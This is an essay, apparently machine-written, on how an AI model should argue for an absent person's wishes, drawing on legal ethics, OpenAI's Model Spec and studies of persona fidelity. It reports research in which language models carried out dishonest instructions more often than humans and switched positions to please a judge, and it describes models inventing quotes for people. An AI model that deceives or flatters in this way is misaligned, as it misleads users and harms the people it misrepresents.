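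The ruling concerns a convicted man's right to a fair sentencing in one state, and it does not bind Daniel or the developer of his model. A lifelike face and voice probably also affect people more than a few paragraphs of text. But the court objected to the attribution, and a model makes the same mistake in text when it writes "I could never forgive you for selling Mum's kitchen" and signs Mara's name. Adding that AI wrote the message would help very little, because Daniel needs to know that Mara did not say it.

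Wales told Gault that she is ready to read her brother's script aloud at the new hearing. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." The words would be the same, but everyone in the room would see a sister telling them what she believes her brother felt. A model can do something similar by speaking of Mara in the third person and using quotation marks only for words she wrote. If Daniel wants to rehearse with a simulated Mara, the model can play her, but it should return to the third person for anything he might forward.

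### What an advocate may leave out

Nearly every US state bases its rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under Rule 3.3, lawyers must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, or offer evidence they know is false. They must correct any important false statement they have already made to the court. If a binding legal authority goes directly against their client and the other side has missed it, they must tell the judge.

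Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers acting for a client to make false statements of material fact or law to anyone other than that client. According to the official commentary, they generally have no duty to give an opponent facts that would help him, but a partly true statement or an omission can mislead as badly as a false statement.

A model arguing for Mara can leave out her complaint about the roof bill, but it cannot write that she has never complained about the house. A sentence such as "Whenever Mara writes about the house, she comes back to the kitchen" is a harder case. She mentioned the kitchen once, in the oldest of three emails. An advocate could defend almost every word separately, but the whole sentence would mislead Daniel.

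Lawyers may leave so much out because, according to the commentary to Rule 3.3, an advocate's job is only to present one side, and the court expects the opposing party to present the other. When only one side is present, such as when a lawyer asks a judge for an emergency order before the other party can attend, the lawyer must tell the judge every material fact needed for an informed decision, including facts that hurt the client.

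The model's omissions matter less when Daniel decides, because he already knows the case for selling and has read the email about the roof. If their aunt decides instead, how much they matter depends on what else she hears. Daniel can bring up the roof bill if he speaks to her too. But if she reads only the model's speech for Mara, she has no way of learning about the bill, so the model should include it.

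An advocate can disclose an awkward fact and still argue for the person they represent. Disclosure may seem hard on Mara, because the rule for one-sided hearings protects an absent opponent, whereas she is the one the model represents, and she can't explain what she meant about the roof. But the model could tell the aunt that Mara resented paying for the roof and also point out that she paid anyway, which people don't usually do for a house they are eager to get rid of.

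The night shift needs more protection. Suppose the manager asks a model to argue for fixed nights before directors who have not seen the staff survey. If the model leaves out the three workers who sleep badly, nobody else at a two o'clock meeting is likely to mention them. The model can argue strongly for the majority, but it must tell the directors that the shift is divided.

A model speaking for someone should not bluff about what that person would accept, even though lawyers often can. According to the commentary to Rule 4.1, people in a negotiation do not ordinarily treat a statement about what a client would accept as a statement of material fact. When a lawyer says "My client won't take a penny less," the other lawyer knows that this may be a bluff. Daniel has no such understanding with the model. He may mainly want to find out whether Mara would accept the offer, and a bluff would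 mislead him about that.

The lawyers' rules also depend on whether a lawyer acts "knowingly", which suits people better than models, because a model that fills a gap in Mara's emails with a plausible remark may not be clearly aware of doing so. A more useful test elsewhere in the commentary requires lawyers who vouch for a fact themselves to know that it is true, or to believe it after a reasonably diligent inquiry. A model can search twelve emails in a few seconds, so it has little excuse for attributing anything to Mara without checking them.

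### OpenAI's rule against misleading people

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a default headed "Do not lie", which covers users, developers and third parties. It rules out misleading them with statements that are untrue on purpose. It also rules out knowingly keeping back facts that would make an important difference to what the user believes. OpenAI also wants its models to make uncertainty clear whenever they need to.

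The mention of third parties is the most useful part for Mara. If Daniel asks for a speech and sends it to the aunt, she is a third party, and the model should not write something meant to mislead her. The sentence about omissions is narrower because it refers only to the user's understanding. Daniel knows about the roof, so leaving it out does not change his understanding, but it may greatly change the aunt's. A model that followed the rule's general aim would consider her too.

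The default protects the people a model misleads, which doesn't include Mara because she isn't reading the speech. If the model invents an opinion for her, the default counts Daniel as the person deceived. Protecting him usually protects her too, but not if he wants the invention, for instance because he would like the aunt to read that Mara is happy to sell. In that case, only the aunt's right not to be misled prevents the model from making a false statement in Mara's name.

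OpenAI lets users explicitly override the default. This makes sense for games and fiction, where people enjoy being fooled. It fits representation less well, because one listener's permission does not make a speech a performance for the others. Daniel can agree to hear things the model does not believe, but the aunt has not agreed, and if she takes the speech for a fair account, it is not a performance to her.

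The same document lets developers create this kind of misunderstanding. In one of its examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model says no and argues against it. OpenAI accepts that the user may not know about the instruction and generally gives developers broad latitude, though its usage policies prohibit some forms of intentional deception. The user can at least argue with an opinion about affirmative action, but if an estate agent quietly instructed the model on its website to speak for "the family", a visitor could not argue with a claim that both heirs wanted a quick sale.

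OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America, honesty and transparency in the newest version mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the newest version with an older one and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. But the rule against lying was one of the parts he chose to discuss, so its details may have changed. The new description also covers what the model does, which would rule out writing as though it had been in touch with Mara.

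### A 70% chance that she would refuse

Suppose the model concludes from Mara's emails that there is a 70% chance she would refuse Friday's offer. Writing "Mara would refuse" would overstate the evidence, while writing that she might possibly have some reservations would understate it and fail her as an advocate. The model can avoid much of this difficulty by separating what she said, what it has inferred, and what nobody knows.

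| Kind of information | What the model could write |
|---|---|
| What she said | "In her latest email, Mara asked you not to decide anything about the house until you had talked." |
| What the model infers | "She would probably turn this offer down. I'd put it at about 70%, mainly because of what she wrote about the kitchen. It would be higher if she hadn't resented the roof bill." |
| What is unknown | "She doesn't know there is a buyer, and she has never mentioned a price. Her email about the kitchen is the oldest of the three, so she may feel differently now." |

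The model doesn't need to hedge the first row, because Daniel can look at the email. A cautious model might still soften it and write that Mara "seems to have preferred" to talk first. That would also be inaccurate, and it would put Mara at a disadvantage.

The 70% applies only to her decision about the offer, not to the truth of each argument for waiting. So a speech on Mara's behalf could open with her request, give the reasons for waiting without softening them, and say "probably" once, when stating what she would decide.

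Admitting the uncertainty may cost her very little. Let h be the harm Daniel would do by selling when Mara would have refused, and let c be the cost of waiting for her. If he signs on Friday, the expected harm is 0.7 × h, because there is a 30% chance that she would have agreed and he has done no harm. If he waits, he pays c. Waiting is better when

0.7 × h > c, or h > 1.43 × c.

If the model pretended to be certain, the condition for waiting would be h > c. This would change Daniel's decision only if he thinks the harm would be between 1 and 1.43 times the cost of waiting. If he thinks a lasting quarrel with his sister would be three times as bad as losing this buyer, he should wait at any probability above a third. The model's honest estimate of 70% is well above that, and he has no reason to distrust it later.

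Daniel should get the number as well as the word, because people understand words like "probably" very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

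Giving a number can also mislead Daniel. If the model is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 people it gives a 70% chance of refusing would refuse. Nobody has tested its calibration for heirs with three relevant emails, and the digital twin studies give little reason to expect precision about one person. So the model should tell Daniel what the estimate is based on and round it, because a figure of 73% would make a guess look like a measurement.

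It is less clear whether an advocate has to mention the 70% estimate when nobody asks. If the speech relies on her request to talk and makes no claim about what she would decide, the model can reasonably leave the estimate out. If it tells Daniel that she would refuse, it must say "probably". If he asks how likely she is to refuse, he is no longer asking for a speech, and the model should tell him the 70% estimate, including the 30% chance that she would not refuse, which helps his side.

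### Lies that nobody asks for

The requester also affects how honest the result is, sometimes without asking for anything false. In 13 studies published in Nature in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues examined how people behave when a machine can cheat for them. In the basic task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. When they made the report themselves, about 95% were honest.

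Other participants had a machine report for them. Some wrote explicit rules for it, such as which number to report when the die showed a three, and about three-quarters of them stayed honest. Others only chose a general goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, and fewer than one in five of them asked for full accuracy. People who set a goal could ask for profit without having to tell the machine to lie.

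The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. People did not consistently ask for more cheating from the models than from humans. But when the instructions were fully dishonest, the models carried them out far more often than the human agents did. Warnings in the prompt reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warnings explicitly forbade cheating on the particular task.

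These were games with small payments, the models are now old, and no absent person had anything to lose. Newer models may refuse more of the blatant requests. The goal-setting result is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what people ask for, and most requests to a representative state goals. An estate agent who wrote "Make up a message in which Mara agrees to sell" would have to notice that he was asking for a lie. If he writes "Help Daniel feel comfortable about his sister's position", the model may produce the same lie without being told to, because Mara's approval would be the most comforting thing to report.

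Daniel could do the same without bad intent. He might ask for a "realistic" version of Mara's side, and the model might take this as a hint that she would accept the price. A model should therefore apply the same standard to claims about Mara whatever the goal of the request.

The results on warnings suggest that developers of these tools should use a specific prohibition. A general instruction to be honest leaves the model to decide whether "She would be heartbroken" counts as dishonest. If the instruction instead forbids attributing any statement or feeling to Mara without citing the email it comes from, the model has much less to decide, and Daniel can check the citations before Friday.

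## When the model disagrees with the person it represents

A model can cite an email for every claim it makes about Mara and still represent her poorly. If it has concluded that she would be better off selling, it can bury her request to talk in the fourth paragraph and give the weaker of two reasons for waiting. Daniel would find nothing false in the result and could not tell that the model had made little effort on her behalf.

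### The case for faithful advocacy

The argument that the model should try hard anyway has three premises.

1. Mara cannot answer for herself before Daniel decides.
2. Daniel will decide better if he hears each affected person's side at its strongest.
3. A representative that puts its own values in place of Mara's removes her side from the decision.

The model should therefore argue for what Mara wants, even when it thinks she is wrong.

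The first premise holds until Mara's ship docks. Her absence also removes the usual way of handling a disagreement. A lawyer who thinks a client is being foolish can tell her so in private, and one of them may change their mind. The model cannot have that conversation with Mara, so only Daniel will hear what it thinks of her wishes.

The claim about better decisions is harder to establish. Freedman (1998), in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, describes an American community where defence lawyers kept pointing out that drug prosecutions relied on the word of a single police officer. After four acquittals, the police began to use hidden transmitters and marked money. Vigorous advocacy improved the evidence in later cases, although some of those acquitted may well have been guilty. Freedman was defending the adversary system and chose an example that favoured it.

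Experiments partly support the claim. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker found that people with a prior bias relied on it less when two opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one neutral person did. This favours making a strong case for Mara, since Daniel started out wanting to sell. But they also found that advocates with a weak case searched harder for helpful facts, which made the contest look closer than it was. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that a person who really disagreed with a group stimulated more original thinking than one assigned to play devil's advocate. The model is always playing a part when it argues for Mara, whose disagreement is real, so it should build the case from her words wherever it can.

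Freedman also gives an example of an advocate adopting somebody else's aims. At a treason trial in communist Bulgaria, a defence lawyer told the court that the defence must help the prosecution find the truth. He ridiculed his own client's defence, and the state executed the man. The authorities later decided that the verdict had been wrong. Nobody had argued the client's side, and Mara would be in a similar position if the model quietly argued for what it thought best. Daniel would gain nothing from this either, because he can ask the model for its own opinion whenever he likes.

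The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises, because they show only that a faithful speech has value, not that its value exceeds any harm it might help to cause.

### Does a role excuse what it requires?

*The adversary system excuse* (Luban, 2007) begins with the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge's 1831 remark that an advocate has no right to do for a client what the client has no right, in conscience, to do for himself. Defenders of the legal profession usually start from what philosophers call the standard conception of the lawyer's role. The NZ Herald sets out its three principles. Partisanship requires lawyers to give complete priority to their client's interests. Neutrality forbids them to turn clients away or make less effort because they dislike the cause. The third principle, non-accountability, follows from the other two, since it seems unfair to blame lawyers for causes they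 could not refuse.

This is an example of role morality, the idea that a role can permit or require acts that would be wrong for anyone else. Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris during the French Revolution, may be its most extreme test. He worked for each government in turn and often beheaded his former employers. In *Professional Detachment*, Applbaum (1995) imagines him arguing with the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier.

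MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26*, a set of lecture notes on the article, summarizes the argument between Sanson and Mercier. Sanson claims that the rule of law needs an executioner who sets aside his own opinion of each sentence. Mercier, who wants Sanson to refuse some executions, replies that if a good executioner has to be a bad man, it is immoral to be a good executioner. Sanson answers that refusing some executions would change the meaning of the rest, because if he killed only the people he personally condemned, he would be a hired assassin.

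Part of this defence applies to language models, though it is a terrible defence for beheading innocent people. If a model argues at full strength only for wishes it approves of, listeners can tell from how hard it argues whether it endorses a wish.

Luban (2008), in *The Inevitability of Conscience*, holds that lawyers remain moral agents with the same obligations as everyone else. He borrows an analogy from Applbaum. A baseball player who hits a home run through a neighbour's window scores the run under the rules of baseball, but still owes the neighbour a window. Applbaum invents a game called "acidball", which is baseball with an added rule that the game's rules dissolve the players' ordinary legal obligations, but nobody can create such a rule just by agreeing to play.

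Luban treats a lawyer's professional duties as binding unless a sufficiently serious moral reason overrides them, so the role can excuse slight wrongs but not grave ones. His example of a grave wrong comes from lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that sterilised thousands of women. Defence lawyers asked the injured women detailed questions about their sex lives to frighten them into dropping their claims. When critics ask how serious a wrong must be to override these duties, Luban answers that there is no formula and the lawyer has to judge.

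Dare (1998), in *Virtue Ethics and Legal Ethics*, defends the role with a much milder case. A developer bought the building that housed an artists' cooperative, the pride of a small American town. His lawyer, a newcomer, helped him raise the rent beyond what the artists could pay, and the cooperative broke up. The town's older lawyers thought a real professional would have restrained the client. Dare finds this view arrogant. People who disagree about what is right can still agree on fair procedures, and the developer had gained his property rights through those procedures. In Dare's view, lawyers who withhold such rights on private moral grounds abuse their position as gatekeepers.

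*The Role of Attorney Conscience* explains the legal scholar Stephen Pepper's view that if lawyers refuse lawful requests because of their personal morals, an "oligarchy of lawyers" replaces the public institutions that make the law. Bradley Wendel also defends the lawyer's role, but more narrowly. He thinks lawyers should protect what the law entitles their clients to, which can be much less than what the clients want. In *Pluralism, Polarization, and the Common Good*, Wendel (2021) argues that respect for the rule of law matters most for legal ethics when politics is deeply polarised.

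Luban replies that moral disagreement should make lawyers hesitate, but they must eventually act on somebody's beliefs, and the client's are no more certain than their own. He also thinks his critics exaggerate the disagreement. People have very different ideas of a good life, but almost everyone regards pain, death, homelessness and financial ruin as evils.

Dare's second argument is more persuasive for models than for lawyers. Clients cannot inspect a stranger's conscience, so they need a public code that sets out how the lawyer will treat their interests. Daniel cannot inspect a model's values either. A client whom one lawyer turns away can try another, but a developer's model has roughly the same values in millions of conversations. If it softens the views it disagrees with, it will do so for everyone who holds them.

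Luban's reply is weaker when applied to models because it assumes a moral agent who can answer for the choice. It is unclear whether a model is such an agent, and training may have given it values that nobody intended. But the point about the broken window still holds. Developers and users remain responsible for how a model's words affect other people, even if the model was only arguing Mara's side.

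### One model with two jobs

Freedman defines an adversary system as one in which opposing sides present their views to an impartial and relatively passive decision-maker. The lawyers' defence depends on both the opposing side and the impartial decision-maker. A lawyer can press a doubtful argument because an opponent will attack it, and can set aside the question of who deserves to win because the decision-maker will answer it.

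In his conversation with the model, Daniel is both Mara's opponent and the judge, so there is no impartial judge. The model also has two jobs, as Mara's advocate and Daniel's adviser. It may have spent the previous evening helping him decide what to do with his half of the money.

Dare's first argument is much weaker here, because no community designed this conversation as a fair way to settle disagreements. The argument for a public code still applies, because when Daniel asks for Mara's side, he needs to know that he is getting it rather than a milder version chosen by the model. More of the lawyers' defence applies if the aunt decides after hearing both sides, since she is closer to a neutral judge.

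Doing both jobs can also distort each of them. *A Theory of Trial Advocacy* warns that a court that gathers its own evidence becomes an advocate if it grows attached to a theory too early. A model that has already advised Daniel to sell may write Mara's case to fit that advice. Advocacy can distort advice too. Richard Moorhead, who studies lawyers' ethics, told Law Gazette readers that he distrusts zeal because it discourages reflection and "our zealous interpretations become lies". After two pages of arguing for Mara, the model may give Daniel advice that still leans her way.

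### The brief first, the assessment afterwards

One remedy is for the model to argue for Mara and give its own opinion in separate conversations. It first writes the brief for Mara without adding any comment. Daniel then writes down his answer to her arguments. If he wants the model's own opinion, he asks for it in a new conversation, providing the emails and the surveyor's report but not the brief. He can then compare that opinion with the brief.

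One objection is that the model's assessment will undercut its brief. Daniel hears the assessment last, and he knows that only the assessment is the model's sincere view. It is as if a defence lawyer finished her closing speech and then told the jury she thought her client was guilty. Lawyers are barred from giving juries their personal opinions, and this rule protects even clients whose lawyers would have said nothing, because if lawyers could vouch for the clients they believed in, jurors would notice whenever a lawyer did not.

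The same problem arises if a model volunteers an assessment only when it disagrees. Suppose it writes 100 briefs, agrees with 60 and attaches a reservation to the other 40. A reader who knows the model does this can treat the 60 plain briefs as endorsements, so the practice shows the reader what the model thinks of all 100. To avoid this, the model should give an assessment when someone asks for it, whether or not it agrees with the brief, and volunteer one only to prevent serious harm.

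Forbidding assessments altogether would be worse. If Daniel sincerely asks what the model thinks, he deserves an honest answer, and silence can encourage people to do wrong. Luban cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people believed they were giving a stranger dangerous electric shocks on a researcher's orders. In the basic version, 63% obeyed, compared with 90% when they worked with a partner who obeyed without complaint and 10% when the partner refused. Selling a house is far less serious, but if Daniel were about to cheat his sister, a model that stayed in its role and said nothing would resemble the obedient partner.

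The model can limit the damage to Mara by answering the question Daniel faces on Friday, which is whether to sign or wait. The model may think that a sale is sensible and also that he should talk to his sister first. If it says only "I would sell", it gives him a reason to ignore a request it agrees with. It should also tell him which of Mara's arguments it finds convincing, and admit that it cannot judge how much the kitchen means to her.

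These precautions may not be enough. Researchers could test them by giving some decision-makers only the brief and others both the brief and the assessment, then comparing how many in each group choose to wait. If the assessment cancelled most of the brief's effect even when it supported waiting, that would be a good reason to leave the assessment to a different adviser.

### What OpenAI's rules say

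The October 2025 Model Spec covers requested arguments under the heading "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". OpenAI wants the model to be balanced by default, but generally to argue for a particular position when a user asks it to. In one example, a user wants an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys, and the approved answer simply makes the case. In another, the model tries to change the mind of a user who thinks taxes are bad, and in a third, it criticises OpenAI for not releasing all its models openly.

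In the Stalin example, by contrast, a user asks for an argument that he was a good leader. The approved answer first notes that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths, then cites industrialisation in his favour. OpenAI counts an outright refusal as a violation. The examples therefore include both plain advocacy and advocacy with a reservation, but OpenAI doesn't explain when a reservation is necessary.

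A separate rule, "Don't have an agenda", forbids the model from steering users towards its own aims. Steering includes hiding relevant facts, emphasising viewpoints selectively and refusing to discuss controversial subjects. This rule gives Mara some indirect protection. An openly one-sided speech serves Daniel's request, but a model that weakens the speech because it would prefer him to sell is pursuing its own agenda.

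OpenAI is also cautious about models settling personal questions for users. In one example, a user wonders whether a relationship is over, and a flat "yes" counts as a violation because it answers the question for the user. If Daniel asks for an assessment, this example suggests that the model should help him think through the decision instead of making it for him.

These provisions deal with opinions on subjects such as taxes and building heights, and with the user's freedom to form a view. They do not mention presenting the opinion of a real, absent person, whose feelings or wishes the model could misreport and who could object later. They leave open how closely the model must follow Mara's actual position and whether it may add arguments she would reject. They also don't cover a request from Daniel for a deliberately weak version of her case, because the rule only forbids the model from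 following its own agenda, and here it would be following Daniel's.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could help if Daniel states as fact that his sister is just being sentimental. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully behave as the document describes, so a model might not follow even a clear rule about absent people.

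### A wish the model thinks unwise

A model that disagrees with the person it represents has four main options. It can argue the person's case at full strength, argue it but state a reservation in its own voice, report the person's wish without arguing for it, or refuse. The best choice depends on who would be harmed and who else will speak.

Suppose Mara had also written that she wanted to buy Daniel's half of the house with her savings and open a café there. The street has almost no passing trade, and the model predicts that the café will fail.

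The model should argue for Mara's plan as strongly as it can. The money is hers, and people are entitled to take risks that others think foolish. Luban and Dare would probably agree, since helping an adult make the case for her own plan wrongs nobody. The model can make a strong case without predicting crowds of customers, by arguing that Mara should have the chance to make an offer before a stranger buys the house and that Daniel would still get his money.

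A reservation from the model would add little, because Daniel knows the street and will raise the problem himself. If the model only reported the plan, Daniel would have one odd sentence from Mara to weigh against all his own objections. Refusing would be worse still, because Mara would lose her advocate over the model's low opinion of her business sense.

### A wish that endangers the person

In another invented example, Arthur is 84 and in hospital after his third fall. An infection has left him too confused to attend Thursday's meeting about where he will live. For years he has told his family that he would rather risk dying in his third-floor flat than move to a care home. His daughter asks a model to put his case to the meeting.

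The doctors will describe the danger, as they did in Carmela's case, so the model can argue strongly for the flat. It can ask about daily carers, a fall alarm and a two-week trial. If it only reported his wish, the others at the meeting would probably note it and move on. If it refused to argue his case, everyone there would be arguing for safety.

The answer changes if the daughter is deciding alone from another city and has not thought about the nights. Nobody else will mention the danger in that case, so the model should argue for Arthur but also state a reservation plainly, for example that he has fallen three times and would have no one with him after eight in the evening. Luban's point about shared evils supports this, because a model that warns of a broken hip or a death is not imposing an unusual moral outlook. But Arthur also regards death as an evil and gives it less weight than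 leaving home, so the warning should inform his daughter without replacing his judgement.

Full advocacy is wrong if the person wants something harmful. If Arthur's recent messages suggested that he meant to end his life, the model should tell his daughter what they indicate and urge her to get him help immediately. It should not argue for leaving him alone, because a persuasive argument could contribute to his death.

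### A wish that would wrong someone else

Suppose Mara told Daniel in one of her emails to keep quiet about the roof if they ever sold the house. The surveyor has since found the rot, and the buyer doesn't know about it.

The model should not argue for hiding it. Under Coleridge's test, Mara's advocate has no right to deceive the buyer because Mara has none. Wendel would reach the same answer because the law gives Mara a share of the house but does not entitle her to defraud anyone. Dare also denies that lawyers must secure every advantage they can get out of the law. Adding a reservation to the argument would not help, because Daniel would still have a polished case for cheating the buyer.

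The model can still argue the rest of Mara's case. She presumably wants to avoid losing money on the roof, and the model can argue for that honestly, for instance by suggesting that the siblings disclose the rot and get repair quotes before they agree a price. If Daniel asks what she wrote about the roof, the model should tell him and add that it will not help him act on it.

A lawful wish can be harder to handle. Suppose their mother's lodger, now 70, still lives in the attic, and Mara wants him out before any sale. The law requires only two months' notice. Dare would say that the law has already balanced the lodger's interests against the owners', as it did with the artists' cooperative. Luban would ask how badly the eviction would hurt the lodger.

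The model should argue Mara's side here but state a reservation, because the lodger is absent too and nobody is speaking for him. It could do this by offering to write his side next. The offer follows from the second premise of the argument for faithful advocacy, since the lodger is also affected and Daniel should hear his case at its strongest. If the model refused to help Mara, it would protect the lodger by silencing her, when it could have let Daniel hear them both.

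### A group whose majority view offends the model

Offence alone is a poor reason for holding back. Luban discusses an example in which a lesbian couple ask a lawyer to help them adopt a child, and the lawyer strongly disapproves of same-sex parents. Many people who want professionals to follow their conscience would not want this lawyer to do so. The same applies if a church council asks a model to present the views of a congregation that mostly opposes blessing same-sex couples. Even if the model finds the view offensive, it should explain the congregation's religious reasons as well as its members would. It should also tell the council that some members disagree.

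Suppose, in a worse case, the warehouse company plans to add six recruits from the same foreign country to the night shift, and nine of the fourteen workers object. Four say they cannot follow shouted warnings near the forklifts because the recruits speak little English. The other five simply don't want foreigners on the shift, and two of those use slurs. The manager asks the model to speak for the night shift.

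If the model made the best case for the majority, it would probably turn all nine objections into a reasonable-sounding concern about communication. That would help the five exclude people because of their nationality, which is illegal in many countries. It would also hide the hostility from the manager, who has to protect the recruits. OpenAI's rules on requested viewpoints are permissive, but a separate rule prohibits hateful content aimed at protected groups.

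Refusing the whole request because of the prejudice would leave a real safety problem unaddressed. The model should argue as strongly as it can for what the four workers need, such as agreed hand signals, translated instructions and a few supervised shifts. It should report the other five objections without arguing for them, accurately enough for the manager to recognise them as hostility. The five workers who raised no objection are also part of the night shift, so the model should tell the manager that more than a third of the shift did not object to the recruits.

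## Training a model to stay in the role

A manager can tell a model exactly how to argue the night workers' safety case, but twenty messages later the model may weigh up both sides like an ordinary assistant. Role adherence is how steadily a model keeps to an assigned person's views, aims and voice. Developers have several ways to improve it, and some work well on invented characters, but it is much less certain that they would make a model more faithful to a real person such as Mara.

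### Drifting back to the assistant

Drift is a gradual return to the model's default voice. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured it by having four models play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, AI judges that had not seen the persona rated the student's symptoms on a clinical questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. The average fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages, even though the models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

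The researchers intervened during other conversations. A two-sentence reminder slowed the decline by 22 to 27%, and repeating the full persona slowed it by 35 to 38%. The most effective intervention used a separate model to compare the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and write a specific correction. This slowed the decline by 87%, but no intervention stopped it completely.

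Leins and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models still answered direct questions in character after their spontaneous behaviour had faded. If Daniel asks a simulated Mara late in a conversation whether she wants to keep the house, she may say yes, even though she stopped mentioning the kitchen much earlier.

A model can also lose a role suddenly, for reasons unrelated to training. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates a personal agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that began to refer to Paul as somebody else. The software had sent Paul's persona to the model only at the start of each session, so later messages carried the conversation history without the persona. When Fraile Navarro recreated this fault, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, compared with none of 20 when the software sent the persona with every message.

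Contradicting the agent sometimes restored normal conversation. But when Fraile Navarro asked "who am I talking to right now?", only one of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that had kept the persona throughout. A developer should rule out a fault like this before retraining.

### Leakage, caricature and agreement

Value leakage happens when the model's own opinions replace the person's. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 personas the backgrounds and values of real people from the World Values Survey and had them discuss subjects such as retirement ages and automation. An AI judge then rated the values each persona expressed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash expressed the assigned values for about 44% of personas, and a small Gemma model for 32%. Only 2 to 6% changed in later conversations, so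 most of the failures were there from the start. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) similarly reports that two of six model families never sustained an adversarial persona in staged debates.

Atif and colleagues found that personas with a persuasive style, which is what Daniel is asking for, had three to five times the odds of misrepresenting their assigned values. The figures are rough and the models are old, but the finding still matters for advocacy.

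Facts that count against a position can also push a model out of its role. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for the legitimate core of political statements and supplied a fact-check with each one. Another model, Mistral Large, classified the answers as critical (−1), balanced (0) or charitable (+1). The average of the observed role's score minus the assigned role's score shows how far, and in which direction, the model departed from its role.

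Claude stayed charitable in all 44 answers where it rated the statement as plausible or verified, but in none of the 71 where it rated the statement as selectively distorted. The average departure in those 71 was −1.42, so about 30 attacked the statement and the rest were neutral. Mistral Large kept to the charitable role 67% of the time, compared with 39% for Claude, but it also did the classifying.

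A charitable advocate should accept a correct fact-check, but it can still explain why somebody holds the view. A model speaking for Mara has failed her if the surveyor's report leads it to argue for the buyer instead.

Caricature, unlike leakage of the model's own voice, makes each simulated person sound too much like a type. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles in American survey data, but 60 to 69% in the models' simulated answers. CoMPosT, an earlier test that *Shachi* (2025) describes, separately scores whether a simulated person differs recognisably from the model's default persona and how far the simulation exaggerates features linked to the persona being simulated. Developers need both scores because pushing a model away from its default voice could easily increase the exaggeration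 as well as the difference.

Researchers can measure how readily a model agrees with whoever it is talking to by keeping the case the same and changing the listener. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) did this with models that chose a position and defended it before a judge. The models switched positions much more often when they were told that the judge disagreed with their first choice. They also argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs, so a model that favors selling may argue less persuasively for Mara.

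### Training on examples of a character

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for changing how a model behaves by default. The researchers first write a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model, the teacher, reads the constitution and answers a set of questions in character. The smaller model they are training, the student, answers the same questions without seeing the constitution. The researchers then use direct preference optimisation to make the student more likely to give the teacher's answers and less likely to give its own.

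In the last step, the student writes 10,000 pieces about its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers train it on those texts.

They tried this with 11 characters, from sarcastic to malicious, on three small models. When they told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally, the trained characters persisted better on average than characters produced by a prompt or by steering, which changes a model's internal state as it runs. The student's writing about itself also helped. For Llama 3.1 8B, in conversations that began in the ordinary assistant's voice, it raised a classifier's score for recognising the character in the next answer from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

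A developer could write a constitution for Mara, beginning with the strangers in her mother's kitchen, but three emails don't contain enough material for ten statements. The last step would make this worse, because Maiya and colleagues want the student to add details that the constitution leaves out. That is harmless when the character is a sarcastic assistant with no life outside the model, but a student writing as Mara would invent memories and opinions for her and then learn them.

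Resistance to dropping the role also has both benefits and drawbacks, because a model that kept answering as Mara when Daniel sincerely asked for its own opinion would deceive him.

### Rewarding consistency

In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used this method on simulated people who changed too easily, such as patients with depression who tended to recover after a few turns of therapy.

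Let P be the description of the persona and r₁ to r_T the simulated person's replies. J is an AI judge's verdict on two texts, 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they are not. Two of the study's measures are:

prompt-to-line = average over all t of J(P, r_t)

line-to-line = average over t ≥ 2 of [ min over i < t of J(r_i, r_t) ]

The line-to-line measure takes the minimum, so a reply scores 0 if it contradicts even one earlier reply. A third measure checks whether the conversation so far still supports the right answers to a set of questions about the persona.

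Abdulhai and colleagues used the prompt-to-line score as the reward and trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 39,000 lines of dialogue. The score rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 37.6% for simulated patients and 20.6% for simulated students learning from a teacher, and it stayed high in long conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning on example replies did less well. They acknowledge that real people change their minds, and that the reward may penalize a simulation for doing so.

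### Steering the model from inside

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can alter them while the model is answering, without retraining it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one way to do this, with "persona vectors". The researchers collect activations from answers that show a trait and from answers that don't, and then calculate:

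v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

new activations = old activations + α × v

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it.

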